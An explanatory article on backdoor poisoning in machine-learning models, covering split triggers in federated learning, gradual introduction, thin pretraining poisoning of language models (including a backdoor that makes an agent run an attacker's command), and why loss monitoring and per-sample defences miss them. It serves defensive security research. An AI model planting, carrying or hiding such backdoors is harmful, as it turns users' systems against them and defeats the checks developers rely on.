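# Backdoors introduced gradually or through split triggers, and the limits of watching the training loss

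## Backdoors, triggers and what the training loss records

A backdoor is behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or other condition that the attacker chose. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Security researchers have studied such attacks since 2017, first on image classifiers and later on language models as well. An attacker can make the learning less abrupt by splitting the trigger into parts and training the model on them separately, or by introducing the backdoor in small steps. Both methods make the attack harder to detect by watching for sudden jumps in the training loss, the running measure of the model's error.

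### A patch in the corner of a picture

Suppose a classifier learns to sort photographs into ten classes, one of them "bird", from 50,000 labelled examples. An attacker picks 500 of these, pastes a small yellow square into the corner of each and changes its label to "bird". The classifier comes to associate the square with the label, and after training it labels any photograph with the square "bird", even one of a lorry or a frog. NIST, the US standards institute, describes backdoor poisoning with this kind of example in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025), and traces the first such attack to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017).

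The yellow square is the trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, here 500 in 50,000, or 1%. Papers use slightly different denominators. Gu and his co-authors added poisoned copies to the original data instead of altering it in place, so a nominal 10% is about 9% of the training set. The difference hardly matters at low rates. The image attacks tabulated by Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) in *SoK* use rates from 0.5% to 50%. A low rate makes the backdoor harder to plant and harder to notice, though in the *SoK* experiments the size of the trigger mattered more than the rate.

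Two further numbers describe the finished model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[F(\hat{x}_i)=y_t\right]$$

Here $F$ is the model, the $\hat{x}_i$ are $N$ inputs containing the trigger, $y_t$ is the target class, and the bracket equals 1 if the model outputs that class and 0 otherwise. An attacker wants a high success rate and clean accuracy no worse than that of a model without the backdoor.

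In the original experiments, the backdoor worked reliably and barely changed accuracy on clean images. Gu and colleagues used handwritten digits, and one of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, rather than sending every digit to one class as in the textbook version. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor. At most 0.09% of images with the pixel failed to get the attacker's label. Testing such a network on held-out digits would not reveal the backdoor, because none of them has the pixel. The attack also worked, though less reliably, on a detector of US traffic signs. With a yellow square, an image of a bomb or an image of a flower as the trigger, the network classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed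 limit signs.

A trigger can be a natural feature of the input rather than something the attacker adds. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, planted such "semantic backdoors", using triggers such as a racing stripe on a car. Language models allow a wider range of triggers. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, list rare tokens, innocuous phrases, writing styles, passwords and facts about the context. One of their backdoors makes the model give harmful advice depending on the country in the prompt. Deciding whether an attack on a language model worked also takes more judgement than checking a class label, and for harmful answers they used a second model to decide.

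### What the loss measures

During training, a loss function scores each prediction against the label in the training data, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights so as to bring the score down. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the training label:

$$\ell = -\ln p(\text{label})$$

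The loss is about 0.105 when the model gives the label a probability of 0.9, and about 6.91, some 66 times as much, when it gives the label 0.001. The loss is computed from the label in the data, whether or not that label is correct. Suppose the classifier has already learned its ordinary task and is then shown a picture of a frog with a yellow square, labelled "bird". It might give "bird" a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.91. Once it has learned to associate the square with "bird", it might give that label 0.9, and the loss on the picture drops to 0.105, the same as for a correctly labelled picture that the model classifies well.

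The per-sample loss is the loss on one training example. People usually plot the aggregate loss, which is the average over a batch or a longer window. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced federated learning, gives the standard formula relating the two. Training minimises $f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i(w)$, where $w$ stands for the model's weights and $f_i$ for the loss on example $i$.

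Averaging makes a poisoned example hard to see. In a batch of 100 where the model gives every label 0.9, the aggregate loss is 0.105. Swap one picture for the frog with the square and it rises to 0.173. In a batch of 1,000 the same frog lifts it only to 0.112. More generally, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned, and the clean and poisoned examples have average losses $L_c$ and $L_p$, the aggregate is

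$$L = (1-\varepsilon)L_c + \varepsilon L_p = L_c + \varepsilon\,(L_p - L_c)$$

so the poison moves the curve by its share times the gap between the two losses. At a poisoning rate of 1% and with the figures above, the shift is 0.068 at its largest, and it shrinks towards nothing as the model learns the trigger. The attacker can turn down more than the share. In the training objective that Mahmoud and colleagues write down, a factor $\lambda$ multiplies the backdoor part of the loss and sets how strongly training enforces the triggered behaviour.

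The average also does not show why the loss rose. A careless annotator who labels a frog "bird" adds the same 6.91 as the attacker does. Individual losses contain much more information, and privacy attacks already use them. In one standard method that NIST describes, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's loss on it is lower than the average loss on training examples. Some backdoor defences also search for poisoned examples by their unusually low per-sample loss. These defences need access to every example and its loss, which many defenders do not have.

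### Who can plant a backdoor, and who sees the loss

An attacker who supplies data has the least control over training. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025), the attacker chooses examples, inserts the trigger and hands over the data. The victim then trains the model, and the attacker later presents the trigger. Abad and colleagues assume an attacker who can change a small part of the data and knows neither the model nor the training algorithm, which fairly describes someone who contributes to a crowdsourced collection. Dataset poisoning is the most studied route, at least for images, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

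Against this attacker, the defender holds the data, runs the training and can record the aggregate loss at every step, the loss on each example, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Monitoring the loss may still reveal little, because the attacker does not always need false labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures keep their true labels, so a bird with a yellow square is still labelled "bird". A model that already recognises birds may give that picture a low loss from the start, leaving no bump for the defender to find. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples.

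A malicious supplier can put a backdoor in a pretrained model before the victim downloads it. The victim then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a new task. The victim can plot the loss during fine-tuning but did not observe the earlier training, when the backdoor was added. Gu and colleagues tested this with their traffic signs. They took a backdoored network for US signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs, slightly more than the 72.7% for a counterpart without the backdoor, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. The Swedish training data contained no poisoned examples, so none contributed to the fine-tuning loss.

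An attacker who runs the training has the most freedom. In the outsourcing scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, a user sends a contractor a description of the network, gets back trained weights and accepts them if their accuracy on held-out data reaches an agreed level. The contractor may poison the data, change the settings of the learning algorithm or write the weights by hand. NIST adds control of the source code, including the random number generator. The user sees a loss curve only if the contractor supplies one, and has to trust that it is accurate. A genuine curve may not even exist, since some of the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues examined were made by editing the weights directly, without training on poisoned examples.

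It is hard to say how often any of this happens outside the laboratory. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice and gives three documented examples: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, attempts on Gmail's spam filter, and a campaign against the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new input after release. In NIST's account, none of the examples involved a trigger.

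### A client in federated learning

Much of the work on split triggers and slow poisoning concerns a fourth kind of attacker, a participant in federated learning. In this form of training, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train on their own data and send only their model updates to a server, which combines them.

Training goes in rounds. The server picks some of the available clients, typically a few hundred devices in the system described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), and sends each of them the current global model. Each client trains this model for a while on its own examples and returns the changed weights, or the difference from what it received. The server then takes an average. In Federated Averaging, the method of McMahan and colleagues, a client counts in proportion to the number of examples it holds:

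$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ are the weights that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ is its number of examples, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the clients being averaged. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples and return 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50 for one weight. The new global value is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.44. The server sends the result out at the start of the next round. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still call this weighted averaging the most widely used way of combining updates.

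Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a malicious client that controls its own data and training procedure, can alter the resulting weights before sending them, and can change tactics from one round to the next. It cannot control how the server averages or what honest clients do. In their word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker with this control needed to compromise only 8 participants for the backdoor to work half the time, compared with 400 for an attacker who could only poison data.

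A malicious client can inspect the global model in every round it joins, according to the table of threats in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). The server cannot see the clients' data or training, and often it cannot examine individual updates either. The averaging step needs only the sum of the updates, as *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) pointed out, so a cryptographic protocol can give the server that sum and hide each update. This protects the clients' privacy but also shields malicious clients, a drawback that *CQSA* (2026) still lists for recent systems.

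Training loss is hard to monitor in federated learning. In McMahan's algorithm, the clients return weights but no loss figures, and if a system did ask for them, a malicious client could report any number. The server can measure the global model's loss on its own clean data, but those data do not contain the trigger, so a successful backdoor need not affect the result. A federated learning experiment may therefore show that an attack got past a check on the updates, or past a robust form of averaging, without showing whether it would have got past an alarm on the training loss.

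### A change made in parts

A sub-trigger is one part of a larger trigger, used in training separately from the other parts. In a distributed version of the attack on the bird classifier, several malicious clients would each train on a different piece of the yellow square, and the attacker would later present the whole square to the finished model.

An attacker introduces a backdoor gradually by planting it in small steps during training, raising the amount, weight or completeness of the poisoned data. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes a federated example, in which malicious clients submit backdoored updates over many rounds. Other attackers wait until the model has nearly finished learning and then replace it in a single step.

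Suppose the defender has a loss curve and sets an alarm for loss spikes, meaning changes in the aggregate loss that exceed some threshold within a short window. In the arithmetic above, raising the poisoning rate from zero to 1% at once adds at most 0.068 to the average loss. If the rate rises in ten equal steps, each step adds less than 0.007, and later steps add even less if the model has already learned the trigger from earlier ones. Real training curves fluctuate from batch to batch, and the threshold has to be above that noise to avoid constant false alarms. A defender who watches for sudden changes could therefore miss a backdoor introduced gradually.

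## How loss-based detection works and which backdoors it can see

Planting a backdoor can change the training loss in two ways that are easy to confuse. When falsely labelled examples reach a model that has already learned its task, the aggregate loss rises. As the model learns the trigger, the per-sample loss on those examples falls, often faster than it falls on clean ones. A defender can look for the rise in a plot of the aggregate loss, but needs the loss on every example to look for the fast fall.

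### A rise in the aggregate loss

Whether an alarm catches the rise depends largely on how many examples it averages over. The following numbers are invented. A trained model has an average loss of 0.10 on clean examples. From some moment on, 1% of the incoming examples carry the trigger and a false label, and their loss starts at 7.0. The expected aggregate loss goes up by

$$0.01 \times (7.0 - 0.10) = 0.069$$

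If losses vary across examples with a standard deviation of, say, 0.4, the average over a batch of 256 has a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{256} = 0.025$. An alarm set at three standard errors goes off when a batch's average loss is 0.075 above normal, and the expected rise is just below that. If the defender averages over 16 batches, or 4,096 examples, the standard error shrinks to 0.00625 and the same rise is 11 standard errors.

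The single-batch alarm does better than this comparison suggests, because the number of poisoned examples varies from batch to batch. A batch of 256 contains 2.56 on average, but some contain four, which raises the batch's average loss by about 0.108. If the noise is roughly normal, about four batches in ten cross the threshold, compared with one in 740 with clean data. A defender who ignored isolated alarms and counted repeated ones would notice the poisoning within a few batches.

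The rise also fades as the model learns. Sixteen batches contain about 41 poisoned examples, and the model trains on each of them. If the loss on these examples fell in a straight line from 7.0 to 0.10 over those batches, the average rise would be about 0.035, or 5.5 standard errors. Real loss curves also drift downwards, and they jump when the developer changes the learning rate or the mix of data. The 11 standard errors are therefore close to a best case for the defender. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, doesn't require the defender to choose an averaging window in advance.

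The loss might not rise if the dataset is poisoned from the start. An untrained classifier with ten classes gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so its loss on a picture of a frog is about 2.3 whether the label is "frog" or "bird". Most experiments on image classifiers use a dataset that was poisoned before training began, so the defender has to rely on how fast the loss falls.

### A fast fall on the poisoned examples

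Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured this fall in loss in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. For each of nine attacks, they poisoned 10% of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and plotted the average loss on clean and poisoned pictures separately. In all nine cases, the loss on the poisoned pictures fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). It fell faster for stronger attacks.

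To classify clean pictures, the model has to learn what birds and lorries look like, and some of the pictures are hard. The yellow square is easier to learn because it always means "bird". Li and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot easily avoid this by making the trigger harder to learn, since that weakens the attack or requires more poisoned data.

They found that deleting the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs and training on the rest did not work. The loss on poisoned pictures falls quickly on average, but it stays high for some of them. Some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures, so missing a few can be enough for the attack to succeed. If the defender waits longer, many clean pictures also reach a low loss.

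Their defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning, therefore changes the training itself. It runs for 100 epochs. During the first 20, the algorithm checks each example's loss against a threshold of 0.5. Above the threshold it trains as usual. Below it, the algorithm reverses the direction of the update and pushes the loss back up. In symbols, it minimises

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

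where $\ell$ is the per-sample loss. This holds the clean examples near the threshold, while the poisoned ones fall quickly enough to get past it, which keeps the two groups apart. The algorithm then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. With 50,000 pictures and a poisoning rate of 10%, that is 500 pictures, against 5,000 poisoned ones in the dataset.

The other 80 epochs are for unlearning. The algorithm lowers the loss on the remaining 99% of the data and raises it on the isolated 1%:

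$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell]$$

At least 4,500 poisoned pictures are still in the "rest", and the model keeps learning the trigger from them. The isolated pictures can outweigh them because the trigger is usually tied to a single class, so only that association has to be broken.

The method cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.73% to 7.69%. Clean accuracy was 84.76%, slightly better than the 83.55% without a defence. Some attacks remained more successful than average, including one that blends a second image into the whole picture (16.23%) and a "composite" attack (29.81%). Li and colleagues suspect that blended patterns are harder to isolate because they look like natural features of a picture. The method still worked when half the dataset was poisoned, but at 70% it worked against only one of the four attacks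 tested, the patch attack from *BadNets*.

Without the step that pushes low losses back up, the method could not isolate the poison precisely, because the losses of clean and poisoned images overlapped. Someone who only records per-sample losses during ordinary training is in the same position. The method also isolates 1% of the data whether or not any of it is poisoned, so it cannot be used to detect whether a backdoor is present. Running it on clean CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 0.71 percentage points.

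### Isolating the poison in several passes

Splitting the training data once by loss mistakes some clean examples for poisoned ones and some poisoned examples for clean ones. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, tried to correct these mistakes in repeated passes. Their method first runs the push-back training of Li and colleagues for 200 epochs. It then takes the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as a "poisoned" seed and the 20% with the highest loss as a "clean" seed.

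The method then switches from losses to the model's internal features. Each layer of an image network has many channels, which respond to different patterns. For every channel, the method takes the strongest response in the poisoned seed and subtracts the mean plus three standard deviations of the responses in the clean seed. A large difference suggests that the channel responds to the trigger. The method picks the channels with the largest differences, adds up their responses for every picture in the dataset, and splits the pictures into two groups by this total. It adds the group that looks clean to the clean seed, which improves the estimate of normal responses for the next pass. The method makes eight passes by default.

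In a final round of training, the model learns normally from the clean group. For a picture in the poisoned group, training raises the loss only while the model still predicts the label it came with. Li's unlearning keeps raising the loss after that point, and Chen and colleagues blame this for its lower clean accuracy.

The comparison of the methods used CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 5% for most attacks. The success rates and accuracies below are averaged over nine attacks, and the isolation figures over seven.

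| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Poisoned examples isolated | Clean examples isolated by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.91% | 94.04% | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | 2.70% | 89.41% | 90.64% | 1.07% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.43% | 94.50% | 99.95% | 0.06% |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the last column comes to about 500 clean pictures for the older method and 30 for the newer one. In a test with more poisoned data, the patch attack from *BadNets* still had a success rate of 99.81% after one pass. A second pass reduced it to 0.54%, while a blended attack took three passes to counter.

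Detection depends only a little on the losses. When Chen and colleagues deliberately filled 80% of the poisoned seed with clean images, the method still found at least 99.7% of the poison across five attacks and wrongly flagged at most 0.62% of the clean data as poisoned. Poison in the clean seed might do more harm. The method takes that seed from the examples with the highest losses, so poison would end up there if the model learned the trigger slowly.

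The method's developers say it cannot counter attacks that adjust the poisoned samples during training, especially when the attacker controls the whole process. This includes attacks in which the attacker runs the training and gradually introduces a backdoor.

### Backdoors that the model does not learn first

An attacker can make the backdoor harder to learn than the ordinary task and still have it work. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a single trigger with several target classes. With one target class, the model only needs to spot the trigger, but with ten it must also recognise the picture, because a cat with the trigger and a lorry with the trigger belong to different target classes. Six defences, including Anti-Backdoor Learning, each reduced the success rate of the one-target attack from 97.4% to less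 than 12.1%. They worked in only a few cases against the versions with more targets, and the success rate stayed above 70% in half of the settings.

This attack needs more poisoned data than the one-target version. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the one-target version succeeded on 87.8% of triggered pictures and the ten-target version on 43.8%. Wang and colleagues closed part of this gap by choosing the target classes more cleverly. In their experiments, the attacker only supplies data and does not control the training.

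Even some attacks with one target class break the pattern. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) plotted the losses for seven attacks and found that the model learned some faster than clean data and others more slowly. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports cases in which the loss on poisoned examples was no lower than on clean ones. These cases are especially surprising because they involved the simple patch attack from *BadNets*.

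Alex and colleagues responded by looking for any unusual path in the loss, fast or slow. Their defence needs 250 examples known to be clean. It records the loss of every training example over 30 epochs, treats each record as a vector, and measures its distance from the 50 nearest clean ones. It then discards the farthest 40% of the data and retrains on the rest. When seven attacks were planted in CIFAR-10 at once, their average success rate was 7.98%, compared with an average of 64.48% under the other defences tested. However, only about 8% of the dataset was poisoned, so at least four-fifths of the discarded pictures were clean.

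The fast fall in loss is also less reliable when training starts from a pretrained model, probably because the model already has good features for the ordinary task, so clean examples are easy too. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) examined image models built on a clean pretrained network and trained further on poisoned data. These models learned the patch attack about as fast as the clean data, and a blended attack more slowly. Anti-Backdoor Learning then isolated clean examples instead of poisoned ones. *Setting the Trap* (2023) tuned the same method on pretrained language models and still found that less than 20% of the isolated examples were poisoned.

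Pretraining can present a similar problem when it uses contrastive learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by matching different views of the same image. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found the losses on poisoned data much less distinctive in this setting and concluded that Li's method would be hard to apply. The original result looks strongest where Li and colleagues found it, in classifiers trained from scratch on labelled images, but fine-tuning a pretrained model is now at least as common as training one that way.

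Attacks aimed directly at the loss have had less success, in the little testing available. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) describes a defence that separates examples by how much their loss drops late in training. Its designers then used their own clean model to optimise a trigger meant to make that drop the same for poisoned and clean examples. The attack succeeded on 99.8% of triggered inputs without the defence and 1.4% with it. They think the trigger did not transfer well from their model to the victim's. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the designers had limited reason to attack their own defence hard, and an attacker who knew more about the victim's model might do better.

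### Poison too thin to register

The experiments so far mostly used poisoning rates of several per cent, but large language models can pick up a backdoor from far less. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

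The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The usual training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The poisoning rates are therefore

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \times 10^{9}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^{9}} = 0.00016\%$$

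Such rates leave almost nothing to see in the average. Suppose $k$ poisoned documents are spread among $N$ documents, with an average loss $\Delta$ above normal and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between documents. Over the whole run, the rise measured in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{k\,\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{N}}$$

With $k$ fixed, the signal shrinks as the dataset grows. The invented losses from before ($\Delta = 6.9$, $\sigma = 0.4$) give a rough estimate. At 1,680 tokens per document, the smallest model trains on about 7.1 million documents and the largest on about 155 million. Even if the defender averages over the entire run and knows the clean average, the average loss rises by 1.6 standard errors for the smallest model and 0.35 for the largest.

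Starting the poison abruptly would hardly change this. If all 250 documents arrived in the second half of the largest run, the average loss over that half would rise by about 0.5 standard errors. To raise it by three standard errors, the attacker would have to pack the documents into roughly 1.3% of the run, but someone who plants pages on the web can't choose the order in which a model reads them. Introducing the backdoor gradually therefore hides nothing that the average loss would have shown. Gradual introduction is more useful to an attacker in a small fine-tuning set. If 250 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, the same invented losses raise the average by 0.17, which is nearly seven standard errors for a single batch of 256.

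Searching individual documents for low losses would not necessarily help either. The gibberish consisted of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so even the best possible guess has a loss of about $\ln 200{,}000 = 12.2$. The model can learn that gibberish follows the trigger, but its loss on the gibberish stays high.

Spreading poisoned examples thinly through the training data does not seem to weaken the attack much. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they put many poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because the same number of examples then produced fewer separate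 updates.

In an experiment with a misaligned teacher model, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) measured a 70% rate of unwanted behaviour after fine-tuning on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, but only 26% with 150,000 of each. Diluting the poisoned data can apparently strengthen its effect while making the average loss less suspicious. With only 500 poisoned examples, however, adding clean data weakened the effect.

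The near-constant count of poisoned documents probably does not hold for every behaviour. Souly and colleagues tested gibberish, which is simple to learn, and measured it at the end of pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to run an attacker's command on the user's computer, and they measured success after further training on clean data. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the training data, their 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of triggered prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the success rate was 20%. Both results come from single runs.

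Averaging the loss over many documents might reveal poisoning at a rate of 0.1%. With the invented losses, about 30,000 documents would give a rise of three standard errors. But Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose, such as a commit message or a manual page, that stated the rule linking trigger and command. Such text should have a close to normal loss, which would make $\Delta$ small and mostly eliminate the rise.

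A defender could instead watch the loss on clean held-out text, in case the poison does general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that under smooth conditions this loss rises with the square of the poisoning rate, so at a rate of 0.00016% the rise would be far too small to detect. Their own training runs followed a power law with a non-integer exponent, which the smooth case does not fully explain. The runs used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do and did not plant backdoors, and it is unclear how close to zero the power law holds.

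### Spike alarms in practice

Developers watch for loss spikes because a spike can mean that training has become unstable. Documented cases of developers using loss spikes to detect backdoors are hard to find, although a developer could well do this without publishing it. The defences of Li, Chen and Alex and their colleagues all score individual examples rather than monitor the aggregate loss for spikes.

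When Alex and colleagues planted several backdoors at once, the average training loss often spiked. Their defence drops any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the moving average of the last three accepted epochs, because such epochs would distort the comparison between examples. They treated the spikes as noise and did not test whether the poison caused them or whether the spikes could serve as a warning.

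A direct test of loss-based detection would need a training run in which the developer knows where the poison is. *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English-French language models, comes close. Its developers put harmless triggers into their own pretraining data, using three Latin words that make the model switch from English to French or German. The model saw each poisoned sample once among trillions of tokens, and the triggers still worked with a high success rate. With the positions of those samples and the loss at each step, one could check whether a loss-based detector would have flagged them.

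## Splitting one trigger into sub-triggers

In the distributed backdoor attack, several malicious clients in federated learning each train on examples containing a different piece of one trigger, labelled with the attacker's target class. The attacker later presents the model with the whole trigger, which no client has trained on. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack, and most later work on split triggers builds on it or uses it as a comparison.

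### The original experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on loan records and three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The trigger was four small bars near the top left corner of an image, or a set of altered values in some of the 91 fields of a loan record. The attacker controlled four of 100 clients in the image tasks and three of 51 in the loan task. Ten clients took part in each round.

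Xie and colleagues ran the attack on two schedules. On one, all the attackers took part in every round and honest clients filled the remaining places. This favors the attacker, since a real server picks clients at random. On the other, the attackers took turns over several rounds, each submitting a single update scaled up to survive the averaging. They compared both versions with an attacker who used the whole trigger, keeping the total number of altered pixels almost equal.

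With repeated poisoning, the split attack had the higher success rate on all four datasets. The whole trigger also worked better and sooner than any of its parts. With single updates, both attacks succeeded at first, but the split attack faded more slowly. Fifty rounds after the attack on MNIST, it still succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 21% for the whole-trigger attack.

The original tests included two defences. RFA replaces the server's average with an approximate geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, so that one distant update has little effect on the result. On Tiny ImageNet, RFA prevented the whole-trigger attack from succeeding for at least 80 rounds, while the split attack succeeded. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients that keep sending similar updates. Under FoolsGold, the split attack on MNIST had a success rate of 91.55% by round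 30, compared with 2.91% for the whole-trigger attack.

FoolsGold gave each split-trigger attacker less weight than it gave the whole-trigger attacker, because the split attackers' updates all pushed towards the same target class. Xie and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the split attackers' combined weight, which can exceed the whole-trigger attacker's weight.

### How the parts can add up

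A linear score shows how pieces that fail alone can succeed together. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a model scores each picture for "bird" against the best competing class and answers "bird" if the score is above zero. For a picture of a frog, the score is

$$s = -5 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if bar $i$ is in the picture and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 2, the frog scores −3 with one bar, −1 with two, +1 with three and +3 with all four. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns these scores into probabilities of about 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. No single bar changes the answer, but the whole trigger does.

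Federated averaging can produce such weights. Suppose the same ten clients take part in every round, with equal influence, and four of them are malicious. Each malicious client trains until its own poisoned pictures score +3, which means raising the weight of its bar to 8. The other nine clients never see that bar and leave its weight alone. The server's average therefore follows

$$w_{t+1} = 0.9\,w_t + 0.1 \times 8$$

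which gives 0.8 after one round and 1.52 after two. The four weights then total 6.08, so a frog with the whole trigger scores +1.08 and a frog with one bar −3.48.

The same arithmetic works for attackers who train on the whole trigger. They raise all four weights together until the total is 8.

| Attackers | Total weight after two rounds | Whole trigger works from | One bar alone works from |
|---|---|---|---|
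| Four, one bar each | 6.08 | round 2 | round 10 |
| Four, whole trigger each | 5.12 | round 2 | never |
| One, whole trigger | 1.52 | round 10 | never |

Four attackers are much faster than one, whether or not they split the trigger. Attackers who split it keep going after the whole trigger works, because each is still trying to make its own bar work on its own. By round 10, they have four triggers that work separately.

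Deep networks differ from this linear model in several ways. A linear score does not depend on where the bars are, but Xie and colleagues found that the attack did poorly when the four parts were in the four corners of the image. They suggested that convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods, could not connect parts so far apart. The attack also did worse with parts over the middle of the image, presumably because the ordinary task depends on those pixels. On MNIST, the smallest parts hardly worked, although a linear model would have given them larger weights. A deep network may also use the same filter to recognise all four bars, in which case training on one strengthens the response to the others.

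### More attackers or a better trigger

The original comparison changed both the trigger and the number of attackers. The split-trigger attack used four attackers, while the whole-trigger attack used one. Even with equal numbers of altered pixels, four attackers submit more poisoned updates and examples than one. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same attackers.

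They then made that comparison in 875 training runs on image classifiers. In the main setting, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random each round, the attackers were active for 200 rounds, and 100 clean rounds followed. Going from one attacker to several raised the average success rate by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset and model, and the rate rose in every pairing. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same amount of tuning.

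How the split attack compares with the whole-trigger attack depends heavily on how long the attackers train locally. On small convolutional networks, the split attack at first trailed by up to 56 points because Lian and colleagues had chosen a training length that suited the whole trigger. When they tuned the length separately for each attack, the split attack matched or slightly beat the whole-trigger attack.

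They also repeated the schedule of single, scaled updates on CIFAR-10. After 100 clean rounds, the split attack's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of one attacker who had injected the whole trigger once, much as Xie and colleagues had reported. But four attackers with the whole trigger had a success rate 22.8 points higher than that single attacker's, and one attacker who injected it four times came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of the advantage that researchers have credited to splitting seems to come from injecting more often.

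The models trained on parts also depended less on the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues compared each model's response to its most effective single part with its response to the whole trigger. The median ratio was 86% after training on parts and 19% after training on the whole. In 19 of the 60 models trained on parts, one part alone had a success rate of at least 80%. Xie and colleagues had shown an example in which no single part made the model read a handwritten 4 as a 2, and had taken the weakness of the parts as a sign of stealth. In the linear example, both results occur at different times. Only combinations of bars work from round 2 to round 9, and later each bar works alone. Whether timing explains the difference between the real experiments is unclear.

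The two papers also report different effects of the distance between trigger parts. In Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, moving the parts to the corners of the image changed the effect of splitting on the attack's success rate from −9.6 to +16.6 points, measured after 100 clean rounds. The move raised the split attack's success rate by 28.5 points but barely affected attackers who used the whole trigger. Xie and colleagues had seen the opposite with scaled updates and a different training setup. The corner layout also did badly for Lian and colleagues on the small networks for the simpler image collections, so neither result is likely to hold everywhere. Lian and colleagues added the corner experiments after the main results were known, and ran five random seeds for each setting.

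### Training on every combination

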